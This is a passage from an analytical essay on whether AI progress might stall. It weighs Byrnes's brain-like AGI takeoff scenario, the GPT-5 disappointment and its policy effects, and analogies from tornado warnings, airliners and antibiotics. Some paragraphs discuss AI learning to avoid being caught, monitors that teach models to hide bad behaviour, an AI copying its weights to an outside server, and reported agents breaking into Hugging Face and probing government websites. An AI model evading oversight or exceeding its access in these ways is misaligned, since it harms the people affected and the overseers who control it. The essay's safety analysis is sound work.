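A language model gets a lot of partial competence from human text, so people find it useful long before it matches an expert. Byrnes's system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. He expects most of the difficulty to come before the system can do anything impressive that language models can't. He estimates that getting from there to superintelligence would take at most two years and 0 to 30 person-years of research, and a team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in that time. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in the scenario *AI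 2027*.

Byrnes's scenario doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He also thinks superintelligence might appear while developers are still testing the new AI, before anyone uses it commercially.

Ryan Greenblatt made the best case against this in a comment below *Foom and Doom 1*. He expects weaker and less efficient versions to come first. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He also expects developers to combine early versions with language models, which would spread the gains over a longer period. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of how language models work, but it took years of research to make them as good as they are.

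He also interprets the Go example differently. From the records of AlphaZero's predecessor, he estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times the compute. If training compute grew fourfold a year, that increase would take two and a half to four years. But a developer that had started small could make the jump much faster by renting data centres built for language models. Greenblatt expects the rise to take between six months and a few years, with some chance that it takes about a decade.

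Byrnes replied that adding imitation would hinder the new system, because a person who reflexively repeated whatever others said would learn less than one who noticed that a remark made no sense and asked about it. Greenblatt answered that the new method only has to make some use of human data, even if the brain's own algorithm doesn't imitate. Greenblatt has the stronger position, since AI developers have historically combined methods whenever doing so helped. But that history doesn't rule out a method whose parts are useless until they are all in place. Another commenter compared this to copying a steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of working machines, but a copy might not run until the last piece was added.

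### Why it might be harder to align

Byrnes thinks language models are mostly well behaved because they copy people. Someone who writes a kind message usually isn't planning a betrayal, so a model that imitates such messages usually isn't either. To show how much imitation matters, he imagines that an untrained model has a 10^(−50) chance of producing a hard mathematical proof, a pretrained model 0.1%, a model trained on human feedback 1%, and one trained on checkable problems 30%. Pretraining then accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. This is somewhat less than the 99% Byrnes claims for imitation, but his numbers are partly made up.

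A brain-like system would get its goals from a reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens. Watching someone queue for ice cream would teach it that queuing leads to ice cream, but wouldn't make it care about waiting its turn. If the reward penalised bad behaviour whenever people noticed it, the system could learn to avoid being caught. It would also keep learning during use, so its goals could change after its developers had checked them.

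Byrnes is less pessimistic than some of his allies because programmers would write the reward function themselves, and the human brain shows that some reward system can produce compassion. He guesses that the relevant part of that system is equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of code, though nobody knows what those lines are.

The contrast with language models may already be shrinking. Byrnes warned that reinforcement learning rewards success by any means and would make models more deceptive as developers used more of it. The break-in to Hugging Face's servers by OpenAI agents is consistent with that warning, though one incident can't establish the cause. If Byrnes is right about reinforcement learning, some of his worries also apply to language models, and research on those worries would be useful whichever kind of AI prevails.

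### How long the gap might last

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that a plateau would buy much time. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI and asks how long the next breakthrough would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years so far will probably last about T more. The usual formula is

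P(wait longer than t years) = T / (T + t)

If this is 75%, then t = T/3, so there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough within that time. Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures below (he rounds 5.3 to five), and the last column comes from the same formula.

| Size of breakthrough | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and language models (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
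| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

So even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as big as deep learning should give it a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s. But the same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 48 years, which Alexander doesn't mention. The rule also uses no information about AI except a date, and the next big advance might not be enough to reach AGI.

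Alexander thinks the rule overstates the wait because the number of researchers is growing so fast. But most of them work on language models. A commenter on Byrnes's essay quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that OpenAI set AGI back by perhaps five to ten years. In his view, OpenAI caused leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and set off a burst of hype, and language models have since "sucked the oxygen out of the room". A plateau could free some researchers to try other approaches.

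Alexander also expects the new method to spread quickly. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and developers now have the chips. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading companies tried proposals they already knew about. Progress would then continue from where language models had stopped. This is plausible if the stall has a technical cause and the new method runs well on existing chips. If investors had already pulled out, there might be fewer chips and less money to try new methods. A new method also might not start at the level language models had reached. It might need years to catch up or, as Byrnes expects, go straight past them.

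### Which safety research would carry over

Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree, in which systems with a recent shared ancestor are close relatives. The tree also helps predict how much safety research would transfer to a successor. A successor that kept the transformer would need few new safety methods, while one that shared only neural networks and deep learning with today's models would need many. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt says that training on human feedback, interpretability and control (containing an AI that might be hostile) would transfer straightforwardly. He expects developers to build language models into the new system. Byrnes, however, thinks language models and the new paradigm are wildly different for safety purposes.

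In preference training, people or another AI applying written principles judge a model's answers. The training works by favouring good behaviour the model has already learned from human text, and a penalty often keeps the model close to its pretrained state. If developers train too hard for a high score on a measure learned from these judgements, a language model may just print the same word over and over. Byrnes thinks a capable brain-like agent would instead pursue strange goals competently. Developers could still reuse their collections of judgements and what they know about the mistakes human judges make, but the training method would carry over only if the new system also started with humanlike behaviour.

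Reading a model's written reasoning would probably transfer worst to a different kind of AI. It requires an AI that does much of its thinking in words, and a system that planned in its internal representations would leave no such text. If a language model did the planning inside a larger system, people could still read the planning. Punishing an AI for whatever a monitor catches may teach it to hide bad behaviour, and this lesson also applies to AIs that don't reason in words.

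Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to find out what it is computing. Their findings about particular transformer components would be of little use in a network without those components, but their more general tools should still work. For example, if researchers can record a network's activity and have labelled examples, they can train a simple classifier to recognise when the network is representing a given idea. In a system that kept learning, though, they would have to repeat this work as its internal representations changed.

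Tests for dangerous capabilities transfer better, because a test of whether an AI can break into a computer network doesn't depend on how the AI works. But the results would mean less for Byrnes's system, which might fail a test and learn to pass it within days. A language model's weights stay fixed after release, so a failed test gives developers lasting evidence about that version. With Byrnes's system, testers would have to repeat the tests throughout its use and measure how quickly it learned. If a single training run went from unimpressive to superintelligent, which Byrnes considers possible, they might have no chance to test anything in between.

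Theory about AI goals and incentives should transfer best, since much of it predates language models. Researchers were already studying how AI exploits badly written rewards when their main examples were game-playing programs, such as one that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Byrnes thinks this work became unfashionable because language models usually understand what people mean. In his scenario it would become urgent again, but it has produced more warnings than solutions. He says nobody knows what reward function would make a brain-like AGI safe.

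Which institutions and laws could work depends on who can build the system. Governments can watch a few companies with giant data centres, but not tens of thousands of small groups. The fictional limit on open models in the "Plateau" scenario starts at 10^26 operations, 5,000 times as many as Byrnes's training run would need. Byrnes thinks liability law and permission for companies to cooperate on safety would still help a little. If Greenblatt is right that the first versions would need huge clusters, compute rules would cover the first developers for a year or more, and governments could use that time to write other rules.

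### Whether to prepare for the successor now

Most of the field works on language models. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He complains that they admit the methods might change but answer every other question as if they won't. His evidence is informal, such as once scrolling through 20 posts on a specialist forum before finding one that didn't depend on that assumption.

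Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind limit the safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* to foundation models (large general-purpose models such as language models) that learn by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters. They justify this focus by saying that they see no fundamental obstacle that would limit the current paradigm, broadly interpreted, to human-level AI, and that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They favour safety measures that developers could quickly add to current training methods, because methods with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time.

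Shah and colleagues also assume rough continuity, meaning that general capabilities won't jump far ahead while compute and research effort grow gradually. They allow for very fast progress in calendar time if AI speeds up research, because the inputs would then be growing fast too. Continuity lets them test safety measures on each generation and leave much more powerful systems for later.

Byrnes's scenario contradicts this assumption, because in it 30 person-years of research would take AI from barely relevant to superintelligent. He concedes that such jumps are rare in technologies with large profits at stake. His examples of simple ideas that came surprisingly late include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Only the chain reaction gave anyone sudden and overwhelming power. Greenblatt points out that the move from game-playing agents to language models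 caused no big break in benchmark trends.

The record therefore favours DeepMind's assumption, and the timing supports its priorities. If AGI arrives by 2030, it will probably come from methods already in wide use, because a new one would have little time to mature. Safety research on those methods is therefore urgent. Research on a successor can be postponed only if there will be some warning, which Byrnes disputes. If a new paradigm has even a 20% chance of reaching AGI first, a field that devotes 5% of its effort to it looks underprepared, especially as the theory that would transfer best doesn't need expensive chips. Moving most researchers away from language models would still be a mistake while those models keep improving.

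### Time gained, people lost

A plateau would give safety researchers more time, but they would need salaries. The British government's two editions disagree about what would happen: researchers make breakthroughs in the first, and investors' cutbacks reach them in the second. The amount of useful preparation is roughly

number of researchers × years × share of the work that applies to the system that arrives

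Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers have five years before language models reach AGI, and that all 5,000 researcher-years of their work apply to those models. Now suppose a plateau extends the wait to 15 years but shrinks the field to 400 people. They do 6,000 researcher-years of work, but if only half of it applies to the different kind of AI that follows, the useful total is 3,000. The field would have to keep about two thirds of its original staff to be as well prepared as it would have been without the plateau.

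Companies would probably keep the safety staff who make products reliable and block misuse, because customers care about both, but much of that work is specific to language models. Theorists without a product to support would depend more on governments and donors, who might conclude from the plateau that warnings about AI had been exaggerated. The theorists' research, which is the most likely to apply to a new kind of AI, could therefore lose its funding first. A donor could prevent this fairly cheaply by promising a small group of theorists ten years of support before any plateau began.

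A loss of funding would slow a successor that needed large clusters. It would slow Byrnes's version much less, since he thinks the crucial research consists of openly published experiments with small models. If he is right, a crash could remove many of the safety researchers while hardly delaying the dangerous work, which would make the surprise the Government Office for Science warned about more likely. Byrnes thinks AGI would deserve urgent planning now even if it were 25 years away, just as people plan that far ahead for climate change and retirement.

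### Language models as builders and checkers

Language models that had stopped improving could still help researchers invent their replacement. Byrnes expects them to be ordinary research tools, like programming libraries or search engines. METR's study of Anthropic suggests they would help more than that, because it attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to staff using AI. However, the study mostly measured progress on well-specified tasks, which finding a new paradigm is not. Even so, assistants that write code and run experiments would let a small team try many more ideas, so the new paradigm would arrive sooner and leave less time for safety work.

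The same models could help researchers prepare. DeepMind's plan includes amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. After several years of a plateau, researchers would know these models' faults well and might trust the models to read the new system's code, monitor its network traffic and flag suspicious actions.

Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. He regards language models as trustworthy enough but not competent enough. A weaker version of the new AI would understand the stronger one better, but he doesn't know how to make even a weak version trustworthy. Spot checks would also be less useful with a system that learns as it works. If the system had spent six months developing a business strategy, a checker would lack what the system had learned and might have to redo the whole project to judge a single decision.

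This objection is strongest for subtle strategic choices. A checker without six months of background can still notice that a system is copying its own weights to an outside server, and security teams can block many such actions without understanding the plan behind them. How long this would work depends on how quickly the new system outgrew its checkers. If that took several years, as Greenblatt thinks it might, engineers could find the weaknesses in each set of controls while using them on systems that could not yet defeat them. If it took a few weeks, engineers would have to rely on the controls they had already built.

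## The GPT-5 disappointment, AI risk advocates and policy urgency

Politicians respond to how fast they think AI is improving, and they can be wrong about that. In August 2025, many people concluded that AI was levelling off because a single product, OpenAI's GPT-5, had disappointed them. The episode is a small natural experiment in how a stall would affect AI politics. It is imperfect because many people never believed AI had stalled, and AI kept improving.

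### Why GPT-5 looked like a stall

GPT-5 came out on 7 August. Users were complaining on Reddit within hours, and Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* recounts how New Scientist reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and how the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, on why people were turning from AGI to practical uses. It left out his next point, that the technology was still advancing very rapidly, and added it after he complained.

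Cal Newport made the case at length in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in The New Yorker on 12 August. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He argued that since Orion's poor results, developers had mostly been tuning cars they already had, and that tuning could not turn a Camry into a Ferrari. He expected steady but gradual advances that would transform programming and academia without massively disrupting the job market. Of the sceptics he interviewed, Ed Zitron, a technology analyst, called generative AI a $50 billion market, and Marcus said $50 billion, "maybe a hundred". A year later, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was more than $65 billion.

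Much of the disappointment came from the way OpenAI released the model. GPT-5 included a router that passed each question to one of several models. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that people sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within a single conversation. OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning and had to bring GPT-4o back. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things", according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*.

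The name also led people to expect a leap like the one to GPT-4, although OpenAI had probably used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that people were ignoring the gains from reasoning models, which OpenAI had already released under other names. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* adds that progress feels slower when companies release models often, because each step is smaller.

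### What the measurements showed

GPT-5 was close to trend on both main measures. On Epoch AI's index, it scored about 13 points above o1-mini, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier. That is a gain of nearly 15 points a year, against a trend of 14. But regular users were comparing GPT-5 with models like o3, which OpenAI had released in April, and it scored only three points above o3.

Epoch AI also compared the generations by METR's 50% time horizon, which grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first increase was 5.2 doublings in 34 months, or 6.6 months per doubling, and the second was 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or 6.2 months per doubling. Growth therefore didn't slow once we account for the time between releases, although Obsolete conceded that similar figures suggest a relative slowdown.

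New Scientist's reporter had relied partly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 44% on it and GPT-4 scored 86%, so GPT-5 could not have gained more than 14 points. At launch, Peter Wildeford judged in *GPT-5* that the model was an incremental step and "very on-trend". METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers June to August, suggested that recent progress might have been faster than the long-term trend.

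GPT-5 was evidence against the fastest forecasts. *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo worked on, depicted AI improving at an accelerating rate. In a LessWrong thread started by tdko, a commenter noted that the scenario's curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 reached 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would close the gap that year, and none did. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, reached 27 minutes.

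### What David Sacks said was wrong

On 9 August David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", using a mocking name for people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post in full. Sacks wrote that these narratives predicted the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he said, the leading models were clustering around similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising.

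Sacks praised "strong improvement" in quality and price and did not say that AI had stalled. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that "this could change". Tyler Cowen, the economist who endorsed the post on Marginal Revolution, was pleased with GPT-5. Their argument was about how AI was progressing and would have been much the same if the launch had gone well. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

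Sacks's evidence counts against anyone who thought one company would be far ahead by mid-2025. We can learn little from it about a takeoff that begins once AI can do most AI research, because nobody claimed that GPT-5 could do that. Before that point, we would expect close competition whether or not a takeoff follows. Sacks also didn't consider that a developer with rivals a few weeks behind has more to lose by pausing to fix a safety problem.

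Part of Sacks's description has held up. Leading developers still have close rivals, and open-weight models are only months behind. But METR later attributed a speed-up mostly to Anthropic's own use of AI, and that speed-up is an early form of the mechanism Sacks had dismissed, though well short of a runaway superintelligence.

### How the advocates answered

Most prominent risk advocates held their position after GPT-5's launch. Two weeks later, in the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) found them more panicked and "harder to dismiss". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over".

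MIT Technology Review interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Helen Toner, Kokotajlo and others for a package of articles on correcting AI hype. In the Obsolete post *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the interviewer says they explain why they are still worried at what he calls "a weird time to be an AI doomer". He chose people known for their concern, so the interviews show that leading advocates were still worried but can't show how many less prominent ones changed their minds.

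*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the AI risk movement's main forum, accepts that there is "a real concern" but suggests that the community's desperate tone comes partly from something other than the evidence.

### How a missed date discredits an undated claim

The people whom Sacks grouped together had made different kinds of claims.

| Source | Claim | Date | Position in November 2026 |
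|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration by researchers and company heads, 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | None | No deadline to miss |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI is "strikingly plausible" if trends continue | 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% time horizon of four hours | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear | Within one to five years | Not yet due |
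| Tegmark, August 2025 | Something people could lose control over | About August 2027 | Not yet due |

None of the three predictions still open in this table could have failed by August 2025. Aschenbrenner's was also conditional on compute continuing to grow, so if that growth stopped, the absence of AGI in 2027 would not show that he was wrong about its effects. The 2023 declaration is a claim about priorities, so it could be right even if dangerous AI were 30 years away.

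Even so, a missed date should lower confidence in an undated warning a little. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance that AI will eventually escape human control, and thinks that if it does, there is a 30% chance of its happening by a certain year. When that year passes quietly, the 40% should become

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 32%

The larger effect is on trust, because few legislators can judge the technical arguments and so they judge the people making them. Suppose a legislator thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good or poor, and that good forecasters miss a date like this 40% of the time and poor ones 90%. After one miss, the chance that the forecaster is good falls from 50% to about 31%. The legislator will reasonably give less weight to everything else that forecaster says, including warnings with no date.

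Extending this distrust to people who never gave a date is less reasonable, but it is easy to do because the word "doomer" is applied to both Kokotajlo's curve and the 2023 declaration. Advocates could avoid failed forecasts by never naming dates, but then they could never be shown to be right either, and a government can't plan around a danger that might come at any time.

Probabilities for a series of dates are a better answer. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts before January 2029. If that doesn't happen, it should hardly count against him, because he gave that outcome a 72% chance. But newspapers and politicians tend to remember a scenario called *AI 2027* by the year in its title.

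Sceptics also have a track record. The Argument reviewed predictions about AI in 2025 and found that those based on liking or hating the technology had done badly.

### What tornado warnings can teach

Meteorologists have studied the same problem for decades because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. A warning counts as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different proportions of false alarms. Where the proportion was one standard deviation higher, a comparable tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

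Simmons and Sutter inferred the effect from casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of each warning what they had done. The results partly support Simmons and Sutter. A county's actual false alarm rate predicted whether people took protective action, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. This is odd if distrust is the cause, since people would have to respond to a rate they hadn't noticed.

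Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States about tornado warnings. Actual false-alarm rates did not predict whether people took action, even though about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that false alarms make people less likely to act on tornado warnings.

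The figures from Simmons and Sutter can't be applied to AI. The weather service is one official body that issues many warnings, each with a deadline, and asks people to spend a short time in a safe place. AI warnings come from many people who disagree with one another, often have no deadline, and ask governments for costly laws. The usual measure also breaks down. Meteorologists calculate

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + hits)

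Without an AI catastrophe there are no hits, so a single failed warning puts the false-alarm ratio at 100%. The ratio would stay there until the disaster that the warnings were meant to prevent happened.

Trainor and colleagues found that people define false alarms very differently, and some count any weather forecast that turns out wrong. People did something similar in August 2025 when they took GPT-5's disappointing performance to mean that predictions of catastrophe had failed.

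American forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, false alarms fell, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave less notice, because their skill had not changed. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that the effects of these changes on casualties roughly cancel out. AI risk advocates who wait for stronger evidence before speaking face the same trade-off, because they would be embarrassed less often but would give governments less time.

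### Whether a stall would help policymakers

Newport thought society should use the "reprieve" to write effective AI regulations and develop digital ethics. A pause would give legislators time to learn from the systems already in use, and rules would be less likely to go out of date before they took effect. The National makes a similar case for businesses, most of which are far from fully using the AI they have.

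Transformer expected the opposite. OpenAI had justified releasing models gradually by saying that it gave institutions time to adjust, and Transformer argues that this mostly worked until GPT-5 made preparation seem less urgent. Obsolete is more pessimistic about gradual release. It argues that journalists and the public now dismiss each small improvement, and that the largest gains are in mathematics and programming, where most people can't see them. Dangerous abilities could therefore build up without any single release causing alarm.

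Some evidence suggests that the launch affected Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, said that talk of what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure" had already spread widely there. Obsolete also cites President Trump's decision, soon after Sacks's post, to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. That example is weak because Nvidia had said in mid-July, about three weeks before the launch, that the government had promised it export licences. In August, Trump settled only the government's 15% share of the sales.

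Selling the H20 would still carry risks if AI progress stalled. The chip is much less useful for training than Nvidia's best chips but very good at running finished models. If models stopped improving, the country that could run the most copies would have the advantage, although the models would be less powerful than many officials fear.

Other politicians kept acting on AI. In the week after the launch, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta, whose internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. On 29 September, less than eight weeks after the launch, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Belief in a stall seems to have weakened the White House's concern about future systems more than it weakened lawmaking in general. But that belief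 lasted only a short time, and California's bill was already well advanced.

A longer stall would also leave laws with old thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* argues that Chinese companies released models above that level, many with little safety training, and no "worldwide Pentagon hacks" followed. The threshold also misses capable models such as Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with little more than half that much compute.

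This gets worse with time, even if the best models stop improving, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The law would fail to cover more and more new models as capable as those it was written for, and during a stall few legislators would see an urgent need to amend it.

### Measures worth having in either world

A government that can't tell whether AI will stall should look first for measures that would be worthwhile either way, such as incident reporting. AI agents can already break into computers, so regulators need the reports even if models never improve. If models do improve, regulators can also use the reports to see which dangers are growing.

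Independent testing of unreleased models would also help governments judge whether progress is stalling. In August 2025 people drew conclusions about a whole field from one public product, GPT-5. Evaluators with access to developers' internal models could have told governments whether the next generation looked better, and in a real stall they could confirm that it didn't. Evaluators also need to be able to report what they find, which Anthropic's redactions largely prevented METR from doing in public. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the missing evidence, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Confidential reporting to a public body would protect trade secrets while still informing policymakers.

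Safety requirements can depend on how a model performs in tests rather than how much compute went into it. For example, a rule could require a developer to strengthen its security once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack. This would impose little burden if no model ever can. But someone must keep the tests current, and developers have a reason to make a model look weaker than it is. A compute threshold is easier to check, so it can still determine which models need testing, if the law requires officials to review the threshold regularly.

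The value of some measures depends heavily on whether scaling stalls. An international agreement to halt large training runs would take a lot of diplomatic effort for little benefit if larger runs had stopped producing better models. But it would also be easiest to negotiate then, because countries would be giving up the least. If a successor to language models might arrive suddenly, as Byrnes expects, an agreement reached during a stall could be valuable, but only if it also covered methods that don't need large training runs.

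### The turn in 2026

The public did not become friendlier to AI while people were saying that its progress had stalled. In a December Fortune article on the backlash against AI, Goldman (2025) noted that Catholic, evangelical and Baptist leaders were increasingly calling for caution, partly because they were concerned about family life. People can object to AI for such reasons without believing in superintelligence. Sacks hadn't changed his mind either. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

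After the summer's security failures, the heads of the leading companies were saying that AI was improving too fast, whereas the public dispute a year earlier had been about whether it was still improving. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed government websites. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research and independent evaluation could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within days, according to the news agency ANI.

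The White House moved less. Axios reported in mid-September that Trump thought a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Two weeks later he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

These are the positions of executives and politicians, so they don't show what the public thinks. The executives also have their own interests, since a coordinated slowdown could protect today's leading AI companies from competitors. The causes are hard to separate because the break-ins, more capable models and Amodei's essay all came within about ten weeks. But METR's and Epoch AI's measures had been rising quickly all year without a comparable change in politicians' positions, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the measures.

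The dismissal of risk advocates after GPT-5 therefore lasted about thirteen months, at least among the companies' leaders. It might last much longer in a real plateau. The change in attitude in 2026 depended on agents considerably more capable than those of August 2025, and agents would not improve that much again in a plateau. An accident involving existing agents could still revive concern, but each year without one would make the warnings easier to dismiss.

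The new urgency could fade in the same way. If developers contain their agents well and 2027 passes without a serious incident, some people will conclude that the danger was exaggerated, even if the precautions prevented an incident. A voluntary accord is poorly suited to that situation because companies could stop following it as soon as the pressure eased.

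## Aircraft, antibiotics and AI winters as models for a stall

Other technologies have stopped improving after decades of rapid progress. Hobbs and colleagues use airliner speed as the historical model for their "Progress Stalls" scenario and antibiotic discovery for "Progress Slows". They also cite past "winters" in AI research as a precedent for a shortage of new methods. Airliner speed is a good model of a plateau, but the winters are a poor model of a shortage because researchers continued to have important ideas during them.

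### Airliners at 500 knots

The OECD took its airliner figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1999 report on aviation. According to its chapter *Aircraft Historical and Future Developments*, the cruising speed of propeller airliners rose from about 100 to 300 knots in 20 years. The first jet airliners reached about 450 knots at the end of the 1950s, and most of the jets flying in the late 1990s cruised at about 500 knots (930 kilometres an hour).

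At the height where jets cruise, sound travels at about 573 knots, so 500 knots is 87% of the speed of sound. Slightly above that, air rushing over the wings forms shock waves, and drag rises steeply. In level flight the engines must supply

thrust = weight / lift-to-drag ratio

The lift-to-drag ratio is about 17 for a Boeing 747 and was about 7 for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne.

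Supersonic travel is possible, but physics makes it expensive. Concorde carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, its sonic boom kept it from flying at supersonic speed over most land, and only two airlines bought it.

Engineers in the 1960s expected airliners to get much faster. According to *Web Design* (2014), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski on his site Idle Words, Boeing put its best engineers on the 2707, a supersonic airliner meant to fly at almost three times the speed of sound, and left the 747 to its second-best team. Boeing thought the 747 would carry passengers only until the 2707 entered service in the 1970s, and would end up as a cargo plane. It gave the 747 its hump to make loading freight easier.

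Cegłowski gives three reasons why the 2707's future never came. Faster planes cost more and more to design and fly. They had side effects, including sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer. And existing jets were good enough, since few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

Aviation kept improving in other ways. The fuel efficiency of new aircraft rose by 70% between 1950 and 1997, and the range of long-haul jets grew from about 5,000 nautical miles to more than 8,000. Passenger traffic, measured as passengers multiplied by distance, grew by nearly 9% a year from 1960, according to the IPCC (1999). At that rate, it grew more than twentyfold by the late 1990s. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen by well over 90% since the 1960s. *We need to go beyond the web* (Lemire, 2015), a reply to Cegłowski, adds that real fares fell by half in a few decades. Top speed alone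 would miss most of what aviation did for people after 1960.

In 1999 the IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* still included a new supersonic fleet as one option for the future, although Boeing had just abandoned its latest plans for such an aircraft because of cost and noise. The report's chapter on aircraft forecast that average speeds would stay near 500 knots for the next 50 years, which has proved correct for the first half of that period.

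### Cegłowski's forecast for computing

Cegłowski argued that computing was about to stall, as aviation had. His best evidence was the speed of a single processor. Around 2005, Intel gave up on a 7-gigahertz chip because it produced 150 watts of heat, and began putting several slower processors on each chip instead. Most people didn't mind, because their computers were already fast enough for browsing and email. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

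He was right about processor speed, but he drew the wrong conclusion about AI. He told his audience that serious AI researchers would describe their progress as "slow and linear", and that the most advanced simulated mind was that of a worm with 302 neurons. Developers were already training neural networks on chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once, so training compute kept growing rapidly even though the speed of single processors had stalled. His "good enough" argument failed because a new use appeared that needed more computing power than any existing computer had.

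### Antibiotics and the cost of searching

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "golden era" of antibiotic discovery from the 1940s to the 1960s, followed by a slowdown as few antibiotics remained that existing methods could easily find. The main method was to collect soil, grow the microbes in it and test which of them killed bacteria. This worked very well until researchers had found most of the common antibiotics.

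Suppose one soil microbe in 100 makes a certain antibiotic and one in a million makes another. Researchers would need to test about 100 microbes to find the first and about a million to find the second. During the longer search they would rediscover the first antibiotic about 10,000 times and have to recognise it each time. The method works as well as before, but each new drug costs far more to find than the last.

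Chemists kept improving existing drugs, for example by altering penicillin to work against more kinds of bacteria. But even a good new antibiotic may sell poorly, because doctors hold it in reserve and prescribe it for short courses, so many large drug companies left the field. The scientific and commercial causes of the slowdown made each other worse.

During the golden era of antibiotic discovery, many doctors and officials wrongly thought medicine had largely beaten bacterial infection. In the 1990s, drug companies hoped that reading bacterial genomes would reveal plenty of new targets, but the effort produced very few new drugs.

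Airliner speed is a level of performance, whereas antibiotic discovery is a rate, so the stock of drugs can keep growing after discovery slows. Antibiotics are therefore a reasonable model for slow progress in AI. But old antibiotics become less effective with use because bacteria evolve resistance, while an AI model that writes good code today will still write it in ten years. The closest parallel in AI is security, where a model's safeguards may stop working as attackers learn to get round them.

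### The first AI winter

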